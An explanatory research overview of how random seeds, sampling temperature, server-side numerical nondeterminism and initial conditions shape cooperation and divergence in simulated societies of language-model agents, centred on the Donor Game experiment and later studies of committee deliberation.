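# Sensitivity of emergent cooperation to random seeds and initial conditions in simulations of language-model agents

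## Agent societies, cooperation games and random seeds

An agent society is a group of language-model agents that interact repeatedly under fixed rules. Researchers use them to test whether many copies of one model cooperate when each copy could do better for itself by exploiting the rest. A run is one complete simulation of the interaction. Even with the same model, prompts and rules, runs often end differently. One can end in lasting cooperation and another in collapse, meaning the end of cooperation by a criterion that the experimenters set beforehand. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran one game five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released that year. Three of the societies built up cooperation and two did not. A ranking of models by how well they cooperate may therefore reflect luck if it is based on only a few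 runs.

### How one model becomes a society

A language model takes in text and returns text. In the usual set-up it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the simulation program has to supply whatever an agent is supposed to remember. The program can therefore run twelve agents on a single model by calling it repeatedly, each time with a different agent's name, instructions and history in the prompt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, defining an agent as a fixed persona, a changing state that holds its memory, and an underlying model that turns context into a message. Each message goes into a shared history, from which the program builds the other agents' contexts. The paper is about how beliefs spread, but cooperation experiments use the same construction.

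The Donor Game, used in the 2024 experiment, is an example of this loop. Each of twelve agents starts with 10 units of a resource and a one-sentence strategy written by the model. In every round, the program pairs the agents and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor's prompt contains its strategy, both agents' current holdings, and a record of earlier donations, starting with the share the recipient gave in the previous round, then the share given in the round before by the agent who received that gift, and so on for at most three steps. The model reasons briefly and chooses an amount to give. The program takes that amount from the donor and gives the recipient double. In the next round, the donation appears in another agent's prompt, and that agent may give more or less because of it.

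After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. The model then writes strategies for six new agents, with the survivors' strategies and scores in the prompt, and the game starts again. A run lasts ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes play each generation's game twice so that every agent is a recipient once in the last round. A single run therefore takes about 1,500 calls to the model, for 1,440 donation decisions and 66 strategies. Nearly all of those calls include earlier outputs in their input.

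### The dilemma and how researchers measure cooperation

In a simplified version of the game with two agents who have one unit each, either agent can give up its unit, and the other then receives 2.

| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| **A keeps** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | neither gains or loses |

Whatever B does, A ends up 1 unit better off by keeping, and the same is true for B. But if both keep, they gain nothing, when they could each have gained 1 by giving. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual does better by defecting (here, keeping), but everyone is worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

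Repetition can change an agent's incentive to give, because agents can make their gifts depend on what others did before. The Donor Game never pairs the same two agents twice, so nobody can repay a giver directly. Agents can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps a stranger because a reputation for helping makes help from other strangers more likely. The agents also do not know how many rounds there will be, so they cannot plan to defect in the last one.

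Researchers measure cooperation mainly by what agents do and by what they end up with. In the Donor Game, the first measure is the share of its holdings that a donor gives away. The second is the average number of units per agent after the final round, which Vallinder and Hughes use as their main score. Because gifts compound, a moderate gap in generosity can produce a wide gap in final resources. If every donor always gives everything, the average agent finishes with 30,720 units, the maximum. If every donor always gives half, the average is about 394, little more than 1% of the maximum. In games about a common stock, such as a fishery, researchers often use the cruder measure of whether the stock lasts to the end of the run.

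### Tokens, temperature and seeds

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

The temperature setting controls how random this draw is. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), so a low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens. Suppose a donor is about to name a percentage, and at temperature 1 the model gives "50" a probability of 60%, "40" a probability of 30% and "20" a probability of 10%. At temperature 0.8, the value in the 2024 experiment, these become about 65%, 28% and 7%. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and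 2%. At 0 the software should always pick "50", although Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that a small amount of variation is still possible.

A different token early in an answer changes the text that all later tokens depend on. Microsoft demonstrates this in its documentation by repeatedly sending the same story request to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The stories share phrases but diverge more as they go on.

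The random draws come from a random-number generator, a fixed formula that turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look patternless. The generator produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same seed, and a different one if the seed changes.

In an agent society a seed can govern

- the sampling of tokens, and through it every strategy and every donation;
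- who meets whom in each round;
- which persona each agent gets, in experiments that give agents characters or biographies;
- the order of play, where agents move one after another.

These draws may come from different generators. With a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, the experimenter's program usually shuffles the pairs while the provider's servers sample the tokens. A seed in the experimenter's code then fixes the pairings but not the tokens.

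### What "different seeds" can mean

In this literature "number of seeds" usually means the number of independent runs, and the phrase covers procedures that license different conclusions.

Strictly speaking, changing the seed means giving a new number to a random number generator that the experimenter controls. If that generator governs every random draw, another researcher can enter the same number and, hardware permitting, replay the run, or change one rule of the game and begin from the same draws.

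In a plain rerun of a hosted model, the experimenter sends the same opening prompts again and accepts whatever the provider's servers sample. Each rerun is a fresh draw, so reruns work well for measuring how widely outcomes vary. But the experimenter can't replay a particular rerun to look for where it went wrong.

Initial conditions are the state in which a run starts or which its first steps produce, such as the strategies of the first twelve agents. Replacing those strategies with stingier ones, while keeping everything else the same, is an intervention that tests whether initial conditions affect the outcome. New seeds and reruns do not test this by themselves, even though the starting state usually differs between them too.

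The 2024 paper shows how easily these are confused. The caption of its main graph refers to five runs "with distinct random seeds". According to a footnote, however, the experimenters set no seed for the models, because not every provider's interface allowed one, and sampled non-deterministically throughout. The five "seeds" were therefore five reruns. The first-generation strategies differed from run to run, but those differences came from sampling rather than deliberate choice.

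### What providers allow in late 2026

The leading hosted models have since moved further from the strict sense of a seed, and Anthropic has gone furthest. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 no longer has a temperature setting, and requests that include one fail. In the older versions that still exist, models from Claude 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Class* reference for its Ruby code library does not list a seed among the parameters of a request.

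OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have switched off reasoning, the hidden working-out that a model does before it answers. Developers can switch reasoning off in some of the family's less expensive models, such as GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore accept no temperature setting. A seed parameter has existed since 2023, when OpenAI (2023) said that matching requests with the same seed would produce mostly identical outputs. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now lists the parameter as deprecated and describes repeatable sampling as only a "best effort". The same page recommends a newer interface for new projects, and a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports finding no seed setting there.

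Google's position on seeds is the most permissive of the three. Google ignores the temperature setting on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and has announced that future generations of Gemini will return an error instead. The seed still seems to be supported. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists temperature but not the seed among the parameters that the latest general-purpose Gemini models no longer support. Google Cloud still documents the seed, again only as a best effort, and uses a random one by default.

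For most experiments on the strongest hosted models, "five seeds" can therefore only mean five reruns at whatever randomness the provider has chosen. The 2024 protocol can no longer be run in its original form, because current Claude models do not accept a temperature of 0.8 and Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own platforms in October 2025. Researchers who need control over the sampling can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but they will be studying a somewhat weaker model.

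### Describing the spread of five runs

If nobody can replay a run, the experimenter has to describe the full distribution of outcomes, and researchers use a few standard quantities to do this. For example, the average first-generation donations in the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs were 44, 47, 50, 53 and 54% of the donor's holdings, with a mean of 49.6%.

The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically lie from the mean. The runs' squared distances from 49.6 add up to 69.2, and dividing that by four and taking the square root gives about 4.2 percentage points. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the mean is calculated from the same five numbers and so is slightly too close to them.

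The standard error estimates how far the mean would typically move if somebody repeated the entire five-run experiment. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4.2 divided by 2.24, or about 1.9 points. Adding runs shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so with twenty runs and the same standard deviation it would be about 0.9 points.

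Readers of a graph need to know whether its shaded band shows the standard error or the standard deviation. Vallinder and Hughes shade their main curves by one standard error. With five runs, that band is less than half as wide as a band of one standard deviation, and single runs can end far outside it even when it looks reassuringly narrow. Their separate plots of all five runs show much better how far the runs differ.

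A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose the hypothesis is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true average first-generation donation, over endlessly many runs, is 45%. The observed mean is 4.6 points away, or about 2.5 standard errors. A t-test, which assumes independent runs with a roughly bell-shaped spread, gives a p-value of 0.07. This means that if the hypothesis were true, about 7% of five-run experiments would produce a gap at least that large relative to their standard error. The p-value is slightly above 0.05, the threshold below which researchers commonly reject a hypothesis, so they would not reject this one.

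The calculation assumes that the true average is 45%, so the p-value of 0.07 does not mean there is a 7% chance that the true average is 45%. Failing to reject 45% is also weak evidence for it, because with these five runs the same test would not reject any value between about 44% and 55%.

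## Why identical runs differ: random noise and sensitive dependence

Two runs of an agent society with the same model, prompts and rules can diverge for two reasons. The first is random noise, which is chance that enters at each step, for example whenever the software samples a token. The second is sensitive dependence, in which the system's own dynamics turn a small initial difference into a large later one without any further chance. Suppose noise in token sampling leads a donor in the Donor Game to give 40% in one run and 50% in another. If the smaller gift leads the next donor to give less, and that gift leads two more donors to give less, the difference has grown through sensitive dependence.

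The two causes need different remedies. Better control over the software can remove noise and let researchers replay any run exactly. But if the society is also sensitive to its starting point, an exact replay is still a poor guide to what would happen after a trivial change, such as a reworded instruction.

### A test that tells them apart

A simple model helps here. Let *d*(*t*) be the distance between two runs after round *t*, for example the difference between their average donations, and suppose that

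*d*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *d*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

where *a* is the factor by which the society multiplies an existing difference in each round, and *e*(*t*) is new noise.

- If *a* is below 1, the society damps differences. Noise keeps pushing the runs apart, but the typical distance levels off.
- If *a* is exactly 1, differences persist without growing. The typical distance rises with the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling it takes four times as many rounds.
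- If *a* is above 1, differences grow exponentially, even if no noise enters after the first round. With *a* = 1.1, a distance of 0.01 becomes 0.07 after 20 rounds and 1.2 after 50.

Random noise and sensitive dependence can both occur in the same society. When they do, an early random difference matters more than a late one because it has more rounds in which to grow. The final distance between two ordinary reruns is not enough to determine the amplification *a*, because less noise with more amplification can produce the same distance.

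Researchers can separate random noise from sensitive dependence by removing all chance, which sets *e*(*t*) to zero. They first repeat a run unchanged to check that the copy matches exactly, then change the starting conditions slightly. If the changed runs still move further apart, the dynamics are responsible; if they come back together, the society damps that kind of difference. The five reruns by Vallinder and Hughes cannot separate the two causes in the Donor Game, because chance entered at every token.

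### Why temperature 0 does not remove all chance

Many published experiments set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness. Even then, a model on a provider's servers can answer the same prompt differently from one call to the next.

The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds down to 1000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces.

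On a server, the order in which numbers are added depends on other people's requests. Providers process many requests together in a batch, and the software splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes (*LLM-42*, 2026). The same prompt can therefore get scores that differ in the last digits when the batch size changes. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that the individual calculations can be perfectly repeatable for a fixed batch. They concluded that results differ mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it (quoted in Willison (2025)). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows their argument and calls the older explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, incomplete. Changes in batch size are not random in principle, but the experimenter can neither see nor control them, so they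 act as noise in the experiment.

At temperature 0, a rounding difference in the last digit changes the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If one token has a probability of 95%, rounding will not change the choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting variations in token probabilities on several types of chip and found them negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding differences also affect sampling at temperatures above 0, because the software then draws from slightly different probabilities.

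Rounding errors inside a language model tend either to vanish or to grow. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of two open-weight models by amounts near the limit of the computer's precision. Most changes had no effect, but a few made the model's internal state jump. They then tested a fine grid of tiny changes around a point where two tokens were almost tied. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different most likely tokens.

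Near-ties are bound to come up in a long simulation. Even if only one token in 10,000 flipped, a Donor Game run of 1,500 calls with 100 tokens each would contain about 15 flips.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared temperature 0 with the study's standard settings in a cooperation game. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each and decide over ten rounds how much to contribute to a common target. If the group falls short, they may lose everything they have left. For each of the five models tested, temperature 0 changed the average total contribution per agent by at most 0.3 units. Temperature 0 therefore need not change average cooperation, but these averages cannot show whether repeated games played out identically.

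Researchers who run a model on their own machine can also remove the noise that remains at temperature 0, within limits. In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), a simulation repeated bit for bit after the experimenters fixed the software settings, always took the most likely token and reloaded the model between calls. Some differences between types of hardware remained, so an exact replay may require the same kind of chip as well as the same code.

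### Noise in coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much such noise affects the results of coding agents. Three open-weight models attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. Each model ran at two temperatures, one of them 0, with each of two scaffolds, programs that carry out the model's commands and return the results. Each of the twelve set-ups went through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

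Temperature 0 did not narrow the spread. The standard deviation of the ten scores was higher at temperature 0 than at the model's usual temperature in four of the six pairs of set-ups, and the same in the other two. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks at temperature 0.

These scores are averages over 500 tasks, which hides most of the variation in single attempts. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times, so it both succeeded and failed on about 37% of tasks. This figure is more relevant to agent societies than the averages, because one run of a society resembles one attempt at one task.

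Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the model's usual temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. Tokens 56 and 32 are still very early in attempts of this length, so temperature 0 delayed the split only slightly.

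In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. The two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens and diverged at token 94. In one, the model planned to search for the relevant class, then searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it planned to check the source code, then searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

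The paper calls this a butterfly effect, but the experiment can't separate noise from sensitive dependence. Near-ties after token 94 could also have gone either way, and the tools may have added variation. To show that token 94 decided the outcome, an experimenter would have to change it and remove all randomness from the rest of the run.

### Separating two sources of noise

In a simulated society, results also depend on who happens to meet whom. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, separated this effect from the model's own noise by holding one source of randomness fixed while varying the other. Their program, Light Society, simulates how opinions spread. A fifth of the agents are influencers, and in each round a random 1% of these try to sway the agents connected to them. In this test, the agents discussed the claim that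 the Earth is flat.

To isolate the choice of influencers, the researchers replaced the language model with a lookup table that always gave the same answer to the same encounter. They built the table from a small network trained to imitate the model. Five runs with a billion agents and different seeds were almost indistinguishable, and the standard deviation of each opinion's share never exceeded 0.006% of its mean.

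To isolate the model's noise, they fixed the seed and let a live model decide half of the encounters in a population of one million. Across five runs, the standard deviation now peaked at 0.14% to 0.34% of the mean, depending on the opinion.

That is 38 to 56 times as much, but model noise need not be the stronger source, because the second population was a thousand times smaller. If chance affects agents independently, the relative spread shrinks with the square root of their number, so the smaller population alone would make the spread about 32 times as wide, which could explain most of the gap. A fair comparison would use the same number of agents in both tests.

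The design also leaves little room for sensitive dependence. Influencers speak to other agents but never receive a reply, so a change in those agents' opinions cannot affect what the influencers say. In a cooperation game, by contrast, every donation can affect later donors, and this feedback might amplify a small difference.

### Committees that replay exactly

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) ran the test on societies that do contain such a loop. Five agents spend 20 rounds discussing a policy question with three options. In each round, every agent reads the scenario, a table of the group's current preferences and the last 15 arguments (three rounds' worth), then writes its own argument and divides its preference among the options. The 12 scenarios cover immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance,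 with two on each.

To remove randomness, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, on a single graphics chip. They kept all the software's settings fixed and had it always choose the most likely token. Rerunning a committee's discussion then reproduced it exactly. They then ran each scenario in 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI, and nine that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

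They measured how far the committees drifted apart as follows. Averaging the five agents' preferences gives the committee's position in a round, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The distance between two committees is the ordinary straight-line distance between their positions, so a committee at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is 0.14 away from the first. *D*(*t*) is the average distance in round *t* over all pairs of runs, of which 20 runs make 190:

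*D*(*t*) = 2 / (*R*(*R* − 1)) × the sum of the distances between all pairs

Here *R* is the number of runs. If the distance grows exponentially, *D*(*t*) is proportional to exp(λ*t*), and a graph of ln *D*(*t*) against *t* is a straight line with slope λ. Shimao and colleagues fitted such a line to rounds 3 to 20. A positive λ means the runs move apart, and the distance doubles every 0.693/λ rounds.

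In the committees without randomness, the slope was positive in essentially all 12 scenarios, whether or not the agents had assigned roles. The final recommendation often changed as well. Fragility is the share of versions that do not lead to the most common recommendation, so at a fragility of 0.6, 8 of the 20 versions lead to it.

Decisions varied with the wording even when each agent gave a single judgment without hearing the others. They often varied less than with full discussion, especially in the scenarios where full discussion was most fragile, though this pattern did not hold everywhere. The results suggest that the wording creates some differences immediately and that discussion tends to enlarge them.

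In this experiment, the scenario stays in every agent's prompt for all 20 rounds, so a change in its wording acts as a small push in every round, not only at the start. In the simple model above, a constant push drives runs steadily apart even if *a* is only 1. The experiment therefore shows that committees can diverge without any randomness, but it does not cleanly measure how much they amplify an initial difference.

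### Roles, mixed models and memory

The published values of λ come from a separate experiment with hosted models. The researchers ran each committee design about 20 times on one of the health scenarios, with identical wording and at temperature 0. Single-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, and mixed committees combined five models from four companies. Agents in some committees also had roles, such as chair or defender of rights.

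| Committee | λ | Rounds for the distance to double | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 | 1.5 times |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 13 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 13 | 2.4 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 | 5.0 times |

Dividing 0.693 by 0.0947 gives a doubling time of about 7, and dividing it by 0.0221 gives about 31. In the slowest committee, the distance would therefore take longer than the whole experiment to double.

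Adding roles raised the slope in single-model committees but lowered it in mixed ones, so more diversity did not always mean more instability. The role that mattered most was the chair, which had to draw the arguments together. Removing that role lowered λ in all five scenarios tested, most clearly in one on immigration and one on health. The comparison between mixed and single-model committees is harder to interpret because the mixed ones used several companies' servers, which may have been noisier.

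Cutting the agents' memory window from 15 arguments to 3 lowered λ in all four scenarios tested. In a second test, cutting it to one argument also lowered λ in both scenarios. This is what we would expect if agents amplify differences by reacting to each other's earlier arguments, although a shorter memory did not remove the divergence in every scenario.

### What a positive slope can establish

These reruns contain fresh noise in every round, and noise can produce a positive slope without any amplification. If *a* is 1 and only noise separates the runs, the distance grows with the square root of *t*. A straight line fitted to the logarithm over rounds 3 to 20 then has a slope of about 0.051, almost the same as two of the four published values and more than twice the smallest. Runs that separate at a constant speed would give a slope of about 0.102, more than the largest published value.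 None of the four values alone is therefore evidence of exponential growth. Showing such growth would also require checking whether the logarithm of *D*(*t*) follows a straight line or flattens in later rounds. Shimao and colleagues regard the reruns as weaker evidence of amplification than the committees run without randomness.

Exponential growth could not last long, because preferences have a limited range. Two committees can be at most 1.41 apart, when each puts all its weight on a different option, and the average distance over 20 runs can reach only about 0.99. At the fastest measured rate, an average distance of 0.1 would reach that maximum in 24 rounds. A slope fitted over too many rounds would be too low, because it would include the later levelling off as well as the early growth.

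A positive slope over 20 rounds is also not the same as chaos in the mathematical sense. Mathematicians define the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, for infinitely small differences followed over unlimited time. In a text conversation, a small difference has no visible effect until it changes a token. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes this pattern inside a single model. After a small disturbance, both copies go on choosing the same tokens, and their internal states may even move closer together, until one token differs and the distance jumps. The paper concludes that such jumps prevent a robust estimate of the exponent.

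Strict chaos does occur in a related system. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed models a weighted average of all possible next tokens instead of one chosen token, so that the state could change by arbitrarily small amounts. Depending on the settings, the feedback loop either became chaotic or settled into repeating text. Changing only how requests were grouped into batches, which introduces rounding noise, altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops but just 7 out of 192 repeating ones. Jones points out that ordinary text generation is a different system, so the result doesn't show that agent societies are chaotic.

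Shimao and colleagues use λ as a practical index of how far runs separate. They do not claim to have proved chaos, or that all committees are unstable on all tasks.

### Changing a single token

A follow-up experiment avoids the problem of wording that stays in the prompt. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) replayed a committee's discussion exactly up to a chosen token and shifted the model's internal state once, just before the model generated that token. They then let the discussion continue without randomness.

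These shifts changed the text within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (12%) when the two best tokens were close, and in none of 2,560 trials when one token had a clear lead. Shifts that narrowed the gap between the two best tokens changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for shifts that widened it.

The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording stayed different in all 15, but in 11 the difference never affected the committee's preferences or decision. Three ended with a different final decision. A single altered token can therefore change what a committee decides, even without later noise. How often this happens is unknown, because the researchers selected these cases and some of the shifts were much larger than rounding errors. They also did not compare the committees with single agents, so the experiment does not show how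 much the exchange between agents adds to this effect.

### From committees to cooperation games

Unlike donors in a society, members of a committee looking for a recommendation gain nothing privately by defecting and give up nothing by agreeing. Results about committees may therefore not carry over to cooperation, so direct evidence from games is more useful here, even when the test is less strict.

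*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing the way a prompt presents a player's character affects cooperation in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player social dilemma like the simplified Donor Game. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the rate shifted by 75 points. Playing against a copy also enlarged the effect by 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 29 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

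Reciprocity could plausibly explain the amplification. Three of the four fixed opponents did not respond to the model's moves, whereas a copy of the model can answer defection with more defection. But when two copies play, both receive the new presentation, so part of the larger effect may come from changing two players instead of one. The result supports amplification in some models but does not directly measure sensitive dependence. The new presentation stayed in the prompt throughout, and the experiment measured a shift in average cooperation, not the distance between individual runs.

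Interaction can also damp differences, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found something similar in long conversations between several models. The experimenters repeatedly inserted unrelated passages into the prompts over 200 rounds. Each time, the conversation moved away from its narrow range of content and then returned. There were only three runs, and the passages never entered the agents' stored memories, which made recovery easier.

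None of these studies applies the full test to a cooperation game. For the Donor Game, an experimenter could run an open-weight model on one machine, confirm that a run replays exactly, and then change a single donation in the first round. Comparing the two runs' average donations over the ten generations would show whether the effect of that change fades or spreads through the society.

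## Thresholds between cooperation and collapse: the Donor Game experiment

The idea that a society's early behaviour decides whether it cooperates comes from the 2024 Donor Game experiment. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that the Claude societies that built up cooperation had been slightly more generous in their first generation. They suggested that a society tends towards general cooperation if its early cooperation is above some threshold, and towards general defection if it is below. A society near the threshold would be very sensitive to chance, because one more or one fewer stingy strategy could change the outcome.

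The evidence for the threshold is five runs of one model. They fit the idea, but they also fit explanations that need no threshold.

### How strangers can reward generosity

Indirect reciprocity requires donors to know something about recipients and to act on it. In the simplest version, each agent has an image score that rises when it gives and falls when it keeps, and donors give only to agents with a high enough score. According to the theory that Vallinder and Hughes build on, this rule can hold off agents who never give if

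*qb* > *c*

where *c* is what a gift costs the donor, *b* is what it brings the recipient, and *q* is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score. In the Donor Game *b* is twice *c*, so donors would need to know the score more than half the time.

Image scoring has two weaknesses. Agents who give to everyone do as well as agents who check scores, so they can spread until hardly anyone refuses free riders, who then return. Refusing a free rider also hurts the donor by lowering its own score. More stable norms therefore take into account whom the donor refused, so that a donor who turns away a free rider keeps its good reputation.

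To apply such a norm, a donor must know how the recipient behaved and how the recipient's last partner had behaved. This is why the donation prompt in the 2024 experiment includes a record going back up to three steps. When the experimenters cut the record to one step, cooperation grew less in the Claude societies, and the small gains of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, disappeared. The program contained no reputation rule, so any such norm had to come from how the model interpreted the record.

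### Ten generations of three models

Vallinder and Hughes compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, running each model five times. One run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini.

The design meets the three conditions for evolution: variation, selection and transmission. Strategies vary because they are sampled randomly, and only the richer half of the agents survives. Newcomers receive the survivors' strategies as advice in their prompt, with an instruction to modify it.

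Strategies became more complicated over the generations. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with 40% and then give the average of the three donations on record, within limits of 10% and 70%. A tenth-generation Claude agent opened with 62%, then took a weighted average of the three donations, added 19%, capped the result at 89%, and gave less to anyone who had just donated under 24%. GPT-4o's opening donation instead fell, from 20% in one first-generation strategy to 6% in one from the tenth.

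Averaged over five runs, only Claude's final resources rise across generations. The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with Vallinder and Hughes, puts the final levels at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a few hundred for Gemini and almost nothing for GPT-4o. The caption of the averaged graph describes Claude's progress as "reliable", but the individual runs look less reliable. The conference version of their paper plots all the runs, on very different scales.

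| Model | Average of five runs | Single runs | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | rises | three build up cooperation, two do not | 6,000 units |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear trend | several rise, then crash | 600 units |
| GPT-4o | falls slightly | all five fall slightly | 40 units |

When runs differ this much, their average may not describe any of them. For example, if three societies ended with 4,000 units and two with 250, the average would be 2,500, which is far from every society's result. GPT-4o's average, by contrast, is a fair summary of all its runs. How much reruns differ therefore varies between models.

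### Four acts of punishment

In a second version of the game, a donor could also spend *x* units to take 2*x* units from the recipient. Claude's average final resources rose somewhat and more of its runs improved, though the runs still varied widely. Gemini's resources fell sharply, and GPT-4o's changed little.

Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65%, and Claude agents in 0.06%. The Claude agents punished only about four times in the 7,200 encounters across five runs, so punishment is very unlikely to have directly raised the wealth of those five societies.

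The mere possibility of punishment may have made agents more generous, since the prompt warned them that others could punish them too, or the second set of five Claude runs may have been luckier than the first. Reruns vary too much for a comparison of two sets of five to show which explanation is right.

### The threshold argument

The argument has three premises:

- The game has two stable outcomes, general cooperation and general defection. A stable outcome is a state to which a society returns after a small disturbance.
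- A certain level of early giving divides the societies that end in one from those that end in the other.
- Chance in the first generation, when the model writes the first twelve strategies, puts a run on one side of the dividing level.

If all three hold, identical rules can produce both lasting cooperation and collapse.

To make the claim easier to test, let *g* be a society's average giving in one generation and *F*(*g*) the expected average in the next. Where *F*(*g*) = *g*, giving is expected to stay the same. If the slope of *F* at such a point is between 0 and 1, small deviations from it shrink and the point is a stable outcome. If the slope is above 1, small deviations grow and the point is a threshold.

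If the threshold is at 48% and the slope there is 1.5, a society at 46% is expected to fall to 45% and then 43.5%, while one at 50% is expected to rise to 51% and then 52.5%. The slope plays the same role as the amplification factor *a* in the simple model of two diverging runs. A society may therefore amplify differences near the threshold even if it damps them almost everywhere else.

For a threshold to exist, giving must therefore fall, on average, in societies that start below it and rise in those that start above it. A link between early and late giving is not enough to establish one.

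The 2024 paper's evidence for a threshold is the average donation in the first generation of each Claude run. The average was 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed to build up cooperation, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. If there is a threshold, it would lie between 47% and 50%.

### Why a threshold is plausible

A simplified version of the game shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose a gift costs 1 unit and brings the recipient 2, and every agent has six turns as donor and six as recipient. A share *x* of the agents are conditional givers. They give on their first turn, when there is no record to go by, and afterwards only to other conditional givers. The rest never give.

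On the first turn, everyone has a chance *x* of meeting a giver, so they receive 2*x* units on average. Conditional givers also give up 1 unit as their own first gift. In the five later turns they trade gifts only with each other, for an average net gain of *x* units per turn. A conditional giver ends up with 7*x* − 1 units on average and a free rider with 2*x*, so conditional givers do better when *x* is above one fifth.

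Above that level, they are more likely to be in the surviving half, whose strategies newcomers read, while below it free riders survive and pass on theirs. But the threshold in this model is a share of strategies, which average giving only roughly indicates. Twelve agents who always give half have the same average as six who give everything and six who give nothing, but a free rider's prospects would be quite different in the two societies.

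Game theory supports the premise that the game can end in either cooperation or collapse, under certain conditions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar game in which a donor either gives a fixed amount or keeps it. When the game has no end and everybody can see the full history, cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Agents must value the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the present one, because a donor gives up *c* now and can expect to receive *b* in the next round. With doubled gifts, *c*/*b* is one half.

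Universal defection is also an equilibrium, even when agents can share information about each other. When agents know which round is the last, it is the only equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues count the 2024 experiment among such finite games, although its agents did not know when the game would end. Both results assume that agents always maximise their own payoff, which language models may not do. An equilibrium also need not be stable, since several agents may change their behaviour at once.

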